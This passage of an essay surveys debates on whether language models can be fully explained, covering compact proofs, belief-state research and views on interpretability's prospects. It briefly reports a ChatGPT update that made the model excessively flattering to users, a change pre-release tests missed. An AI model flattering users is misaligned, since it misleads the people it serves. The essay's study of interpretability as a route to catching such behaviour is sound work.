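Suppose a model has a million skills and uses the $k$-th most common one in proportion to $1/k$, a pattern known as Zipf's law because the linguist George Zipf described it for words. If researchers explain the thousand most common skills, they cover

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{1{,}000} 1/k}{\sum_{k=1}^{1{,}000{,}000} 1/k} = \frac{7.49}{14.39} \approx 52\%$$

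of all uses. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many skills a model has or whether they can be counted. The result also depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. In Michaud and colleagues' theory they fall somewhat faster than $1/k$, so the last column of the table uses $1/k^{1.1}$:

| Skills explained | Share of uses, $1/k$ | Share of uses, $1/k^{1.1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 33% |
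| 100 | 36% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 82% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 92% |

With the first pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of skills explained adds 16 percentage points. Each of Gao and colleagues' circuits took a day to explain. At that rate, one person would need about four years of working days to explain a thousand skills, and nearly forty more years to gain the next 16 points.

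Loss can rise only slightly even when much of the tail is missing. Bushnaq has pointed out that a sparse autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. Conmy, an interpretability researcher, responded to the claim that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. The 98% is relative to a baseline that only counts words or word pairs. If that baseline had a loss of 5 and the full model a loss of 2, 98% would correspond to a loss of 2.06.

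Conmy answered that performance on all text doesn't matter if researchers judge explanations on narrow tasks. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a model chooses between two names, but it doesn't help Bushnaq much, because talking is about as broad as a task can be.

Researchers are still studying what larger models gain. In June 2026, Goodfire, the interpretability company that published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, listed a new paper, *Why Larger Models Learn More*, on the effects of capacity, interference and how well models retain rare tasks. If large models mainly add rare skills to the common ones, an explanation of a small model would also apply to the common skills of a large one, but it would explain little about why people prefer the large one. A participant in Bushnaq's thread had a similar doubt about starting with TinyStories models, because they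 didn't know where the important gap lies in the progression from those models to GPT-2 to GPT-4.

The argument is weakest in its step from the number of skills to the number of mechanisms. Repeating *Velk* and repeating *Dursley* could count as two skills, since a text rarely requires both, but the same induction heads can do both. Naming the capitals of 200 countries takes one line of code and a table. So a million skills might need only a few thousand mechanisms, or a few hundred, and the common mechanisms would cover a much larger share of uses than the common skills do. Much of Bushnaq's original question could also be answered without the whole tail, by a program that could talk like a four-year-old.

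Still, researchers can't simply leave out the rare skills, because a story can depend on a single word such as *locksmith*.

### What proofs reveal about length

All these arguments depend on how one measures the length of an explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured it by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

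The algorithm is simple. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. For the numbers 12, 40, 7 and 38, the head therefore gives 40 about twelve times as much attention as 38 and almost none to the other two, so 40 gets the highest score.

Gross and colleagues then wrote programs that calculate an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. The simplest program runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million of them, and counts the right answers. The others use knowledge of how the model works to check fewer cases. One way is to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. If the model is right about 12, 40, 12, 38 and 7, 40, 7, 38 and a few similar inputs, it must also be right about 12, 40, 7, 38. Wherever a program doesn't calculate something exactly, it has to use a worst-case value.

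| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on the size of the numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The trick in the last two rows avoids contradictory assumptions. If two parts of the model depend on the same number, a careless proof might use the worst case for each part separately, such as 5 for one and 60 for the other. Gross and colleagues could avoid much of this because they knew which parts hardly vary. They then got a guarantee twice as high with the same number of operations.

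Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the model. Some short proofs assumed that attention depended only on the size of the numbers, and these gave higher guarantees for models that fit the assumption more closely. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the proof method for assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

Someone who worked on these proofs also wrote the reply to Bushnaq, which compares an explanation with the record of the model's whole computation instead of with its weights. The proofs show why the record is a useful comparison. The program that tries every input has the shortest code, a loop that runs the model and counts, but it explains nothing, and the record of its run contains 141 trillion operations. Proofs that use an understanding of the model have longer code but shorter records.

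By this measure, even the sceptic's "tremendously complex" account would be a great success. For the smallest GPT-2, the record for a billion tokens would contain about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, and an explanation with tens of megabytes of tables would be small by comparison.

This seems right about what makes an explanation informative, but it doesn't cover when a person would find one illuminating. The models that pick the largest number have only 8,320 weights, and one sentence describes how they work. Yet the shortest useful proofs of their accuracy take about 2 million operations and guarantee much less than the true accuracy. The sentence is illuminating, but nobody would learn how the models work by reading those operations. Most of the proof deals with small effects that the sentence leaves out.

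Those small effects are themselves a problem. When Gross and colleagues slightly simplified each of several weight tables, the actual error stayed small, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues had a similar weakness under adversarial search.

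This is a serious obstacle to a guarantee, and Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about typical cases instead of worst cases. It matters less for Bushnaq's purpose, just as an explanation of a combustion engine doesn't have to prove that vibrations in the bodywork will never add up and shake the car apart.

### Should anyone still attempt it?

The best-known general case against the project is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott. They argue that years of work and investment have produced little practical insight. They also think the goal is probably out of reach, because a model with terabytes of weights is too complex to compress into something a person can grasp. People don't understand the weather by tracing every molecule, or a large organisation by tracing every employee. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather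 work from the top down, starting with patterns in a model's overall behaviour and in how it represents things.

Their complaint about results has some force. The opening statement of *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, had already made the same complaint, that the methods of the time failed to explain much of the models' performance, which suggested they were far from ambitious success. But the statement also described early results from methods like sparse autoencoders as encouraging, and said it was hard to be confident that a new field would fail. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered 12% of the pretraining compute for a small model, which is progress in measurement more than a refutation of the complaint.

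The comparison with the weather is a weaker objection to Bushnaq than it looks. Meteorologists can't follow every molecule, but they know that warm air rises and that moist air cools as it rises, producing clouds and rain. Their forecasting programs apply a page of physical equations to an enormous table of measurements. Bushnaq asked for this kind of explanation when he said he didn't want a description of every plate and cable. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument counts against an inventory of all the parts, but it counts against a program sketch only if language has no simple principles like the rising of warm air. The comparison with the weather can't show whether language has such principles.

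Google DeepMind's interpretability team has changed its aims for more practical reasons. By 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs the team and led the attempt to read the athletes' sports out of a model, had given up hope of full reverse engineering. That March, the team reported that simple probes recognised harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts better than sparse autoencoders did, and it made autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December, recommends choosing problems where success can be measured and trying the simplest method first.

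This is a judgement about where researchers' time does the most good. A partial understanding can be enough to catch a model behaving badly, and the team wants results before much more capable models arrive. Neither reason rules out a full explanation that is illuminating. A probe that recognises harmful requests also doesn't explain how a program can talk.

Others have defended the more ambitious goal. Leo Gao, who worked on the models with few connections, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that claims that the goal had failed were exaggerated, and that progress towards it is measurable. Bushnaq had argued with a sceptic before his thread, in a discussion that Mateusz, Charbel and Lucius published as *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*. The sceptic first claimed that interpretability can't be used to check models for deception,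 which is again mostly an objection about usefulness.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* starts with an incident in which an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem and gave the company little insight into what the update had changed inside the model. The incident is a good reason to want an explanation, but it isn't evidence about how long that explanation would be.

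An experiment proposed in Bushnaq's thread could provide better evidence than any of these essays. Researchers would explain a TinyStories model completely, as code with lookup tables, then ask whether the explanation feels sufficiently compressed and whether a simpler one exists. If the result were a few thousand lines of code and 9 megabytes of word associations, the sceptic would be wrong about small models at least. If the code itself ran to megabytes and nobody could shorten it, the sceptic would have a strong case, since these models only write stories for small children.

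## Could principles of learning do the work of a program sketch?

Even if the code behind a TinyStories model took up megabytes, people might understand the principles that produced it. The person in Bushnaq's thread who might have settled for such principles also suggested building a machine that talks only in a toy language. GPT-4's full ability seemed to have too much structure for anyone to build from first principles.

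### Understanding the recipe instead of the network

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) had made a similar case about neural networks and brains. Students can understand the code that defines a network for recognising objects, which takes fewer than 100 lines. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that, for now, people understand such networks best through their architecture, their objective (the loss), their learning rule and the source of their data.

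Lillicrap and Kording mainly argue that some abilities can't be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Perfect play at Go needs so many rules that nobody knows the number, and a player who has learned a few of them can still improve a lot by learning the rest. Much of what people know about the world is also hard to reduce to a few rules. For example, balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but you couldn't work that out from any principle. Lillicrap and Kording therefore expect a system with human abilities to be even harder to compress than a Go program.

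Lillicrap and Kording also reject a comparison with physics. Temperature and pressure can describe a gas without tracking its atoms because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each brain cell, however, may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They think a short model might predict eye movements, but doubt it could do tasks that depend on a complicated world.

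But the code that uses a long list of facts, such as a telephone directory, may still be short. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that someone might find an "intermediate language" for writing powerful networks directly, without a learning procedure. Bushnaq asked for almost exactly that five years later.

### Why a talking machine arises, and how it works

One objection is that the recipe explains why a talking machine arises but not how it works. Natural selection explains why animals have eyes, but someone who knew only about natural selection wouldn't know that a lens focuses light. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the learning rule and the entire training history. Even so, it is still an open question what it would mean to understand such a network.

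Lillicrap and Kording can answer that the recipe is more useful than the weights, because people can use it to build variants for new tasks. It even has some gears. If someone deleted the loss function, a reader could tell that something must score the predictions. But Wentworth's definition requires predictions about the inside of the trained network, and the recipe provides none. A principle of learning would help Bushnaq much more if people could use it to predict what training puts there, and researchers have found such principles for some toy languages.

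### A toy language with a hidden mood

Suppose a speaker has two words, *yes* and *no*, and two moods. In a cheerful mood the speaker says *yes* 80% of the time, and in a gloomy mood 20%. After each word, the mood changes with 10% probability. This is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a token at each step. A program needs only those three numbers to generate this language.

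Predicting the next word is harder, because a listener never sees the mood. Let $b$ be the listener's probability that the speaker is cheerful, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that a cheerful and a gloomy speaker would say the word just heard. Bayes' rule, together with the chance of a change of mood, gives the new belief:

$$b' = \frac{0.9\,b\,p + 0.1\,(1-b)\,q}{b\,p + (1-b)\,q}$$

Starting from 50%, a *yes* gives (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.74.

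| Words heard | Belief that the speaker is cheerful | Probability that *yes* comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| *yes* | 74% | 64% |
| *yes yes* | 84% | 70% |
| *yes yes no* | 55% | 53% |
| *no yes no* | 30% | 38% |

The last two rows end in the same two words, so a 3-gram model would make the same prediction for both. The belief differs between them because it is a single number that also reflects whatever still matters from earlier words.

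Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that transformers trained only to predict the next token would contain such beliefs. They trained one on data from a process with three hidden states, where each belief is a point in a triangle and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear probe found this fractal in a plane within the model's 64-number residual stream. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which text, the probe no longer found it.

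Another of their processes produces two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The first digit doesn't help predict the second, but the model needs it to predict the third. If the model stored only its next-token predictions, it would lose the first digit. Differences between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations, while differences between the next-token predictions accounted for 31%.

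The theory doesn't require a model to store its beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. A transformer with hand-set weights solved the digit task perfectly without storing beliefs that way. Shai and colleagues also did not show how a trained model updates its beliefs.

### Predicting what the attention heads do

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the answer for one-layer transformers in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Bayes' rule processes words one after another, but an attention head handles all earlier words at once. They proposed that the head adds up a separate correction for each word, as if the other words weren't there.

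In the toy language, the latest word shifts the belief by 24 percentage points. The shift shrinks by a fifth for each word further back, because the mood may have changed since. For *yes yes no*, the shifts are 15, 19 and −24 points, which gives a belief of about 61% instead of the correct 55%. The MLP layer has to correct this error.

Piotrowski and colleagues tested the theory on processes with three hidden states. Attention faded with distance at the predicted rate, and what the head wrote to the stream closely matched the theory. The theory also predicted when one head would not be enough. If the mood usually changed after each word, an old *yes* would switch between counting for and against a cheerful mood with each new word. Attention weights can't be negative, so a second head has to supply the opposite sign. Models with one head did worse on such processes, and models with two converged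 to the predicted solution.

This explanation passes the gears-level tests about as well as anything in interpretability. Someone who forgot how quickly attention fades could calculate it from how often the hidden state changes. But Piotrowski and colleagues didn't derive how the MLP layer makes its correction, and they studied only one family of artificial processes.

### From moods to English

English would need far more hidden states, to track things like the topic, the speaker, the tense and the location of someone's keys. Five hidden variables with three values each already have 243 combinations, so a joint belief about all of them takes 242 numbers, whereas a separate belief about each variable takes two, or 10 in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) trained transformers on five processes of this size, with each token combining the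 outputs of all five, and the models used about 10 dimensions. Early in training, models favoured separate beliefs even when links between the processes made separate beliefs less accurate.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary-looking text while pushing its activations, at every token, along one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, and the active one sometimes changed to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million weights on the text. A probe of the transformer's activations identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole setup. A probe of a control model, trained on text that jumped between directions in any order, reached 52%. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the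 directions themselves, and a small part came from learning how they follow one another.

Large models also track hidden states that they meet for the first time in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings generated by 40 hidden Markov models, each using an alphabet of two or three letters. Linear probes recovered between 83% and 99% of the variation in the correct beliefs about the hidden states. When the researchers replaced the belief at the last ten tokens, the models' predictions moved towards what the new belief implied, while random beliefs had no such effect. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement might have worked only through the next-token prediction contained in each belief. They also chose processes that the models could predict well.

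In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden states because they had chosen them. According to the theory, `update_scene` in the program sketch has to keep everything in the text so far that affects what may follow, including the fact that Nora and Tim are locked out. The theory also supplies a formula for updating this information. But the formula requires a description of how likely every word is in every situation and how situations lead to one another, which nobody can write down for English. Jerpelea remarks that if people could model English with a set of Markov models, they wouldn't need large language models.

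The toy-language proposal has the same weakness, since whoever designs the language already knows its hidden structure. The proposal could still produce something like Bushnaq's engine if the language were rich enough. The language would need stories with characters who want and lose things, and with consequences that the text never states. The *yes* and *no* language has none of this, and neither do the artificial grammars used to study phrase structure.

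### The order in which abilities appear

Other theories explain why a model learns some things before others. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied models whose training texts each follow a different n-gram table. A model can't memorise the tables, so it has to count within the text in front of it. Suppose the text so far is *a b a c a b a*:

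| Rule | What it counts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gram | all tokens so far | *a* (4 of 7) |
| 2-gram | what followed *a* | *b* (2 of 3) |
| 3-gram | what followed *b a* | *c* (1 of 1) |

During training on texts from 4-gram tables, the loss fell in steps. It levelled off near the loss of the 1-gram rule, then the 2-gram rule, then the 3-gram rule, before reaching that of the full 4-gram rule.

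The explanation concerns the slope that the optimizer follows. For each weight, the slope is an average of the model's errors, each multiplied by how much the weight affects that prediction. Suppose a model looks only at the last token and has learned the 2-gram rule. Its predictions are too high in some texts and too low in others, depending on the second-to-last token. If small changes to its weights also affect only how it uses the last token, these errors cancel in the average. The slope is then almost zero, and training stalls even though a better rule exists. Varre and colleagues proved this for a simplified two-layer transformer without MLP layers, in the limit of very long texts and very large weights.

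Within this setting, the theory has gears. If the height of one plateau were missing, someone could calculate it from the corresponding rule, and each rule is a program that a person can write. But a slope near zero doesn't determine how long a plateau lasts. Michaelov and colleagues found that language models also pass through n-gram-like phases, but nobody has a similar sequence of rules that leads from n-grams to consistent characters and plots.

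Training doesn't always move from simple rules to complicated ones either. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a phenomenon called grokking, in which a network appears only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to handle new ones. The network's internal workings usually become simpler as this happens. A general theory of learning stages would have to predict both when a model adds detail to a rule and when it replaces many memorised cases with a simpler rule.

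### Laws of meaning

The most ambitious proposal comes from the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram. In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), he concluded from ChatGPT's success that language, and the thinking behind it, must be "simpler and more 'law like'" than people had believed. Ordinary grammar restricts word order but allows sentences that make no sense. Wolfram expects a "semantic grammar" to rule these out, and thinks ChatGPT has implicitly discovered one.

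A small part of such a grammar has existed since Aristotle. If all locksmiths carry tools and Nora is a locksmith, then Nora carries tools, and the same pattern works for any other trade. This part passes Valentine's third test, because a reader can work out the conclusion if someone erases it.

Wolfram also considered whether meaning follows laws of motion. The numbers inside the model define a point in a space, and the point moves as the text grows. If it followed a simple path, such as the shortest route across a curved surface, a short formula might predict where the text goes next. But when Wolfram plotted the point's actual paths, they looked like a mess, and he admitted that they gave little hope of finding laws this way.

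ChatGPT's success is weak evidence for the conjecture. It shows that a network with billions of weights can learn to write from an enormous amount of text, but that could be true even if language followed millions of small rules. Language models can add numbers using a collection of narrow rules, so good performance doesn't imply that a model works by simple laws.

The conjecture predicts that a compact semantic grammar exists but doesn't specify any new rule in it, so it has no gears to test, and a failed search can't refute it. As of 2026, nobody has written such a grammar that lets a program produce ordinary text. A proposed grammar could first be tested on the paragraph about Nora and Tim, where it would have to explain why keys left in a coat at home make *rang a locksmith* more sensible than *rang a bell*.
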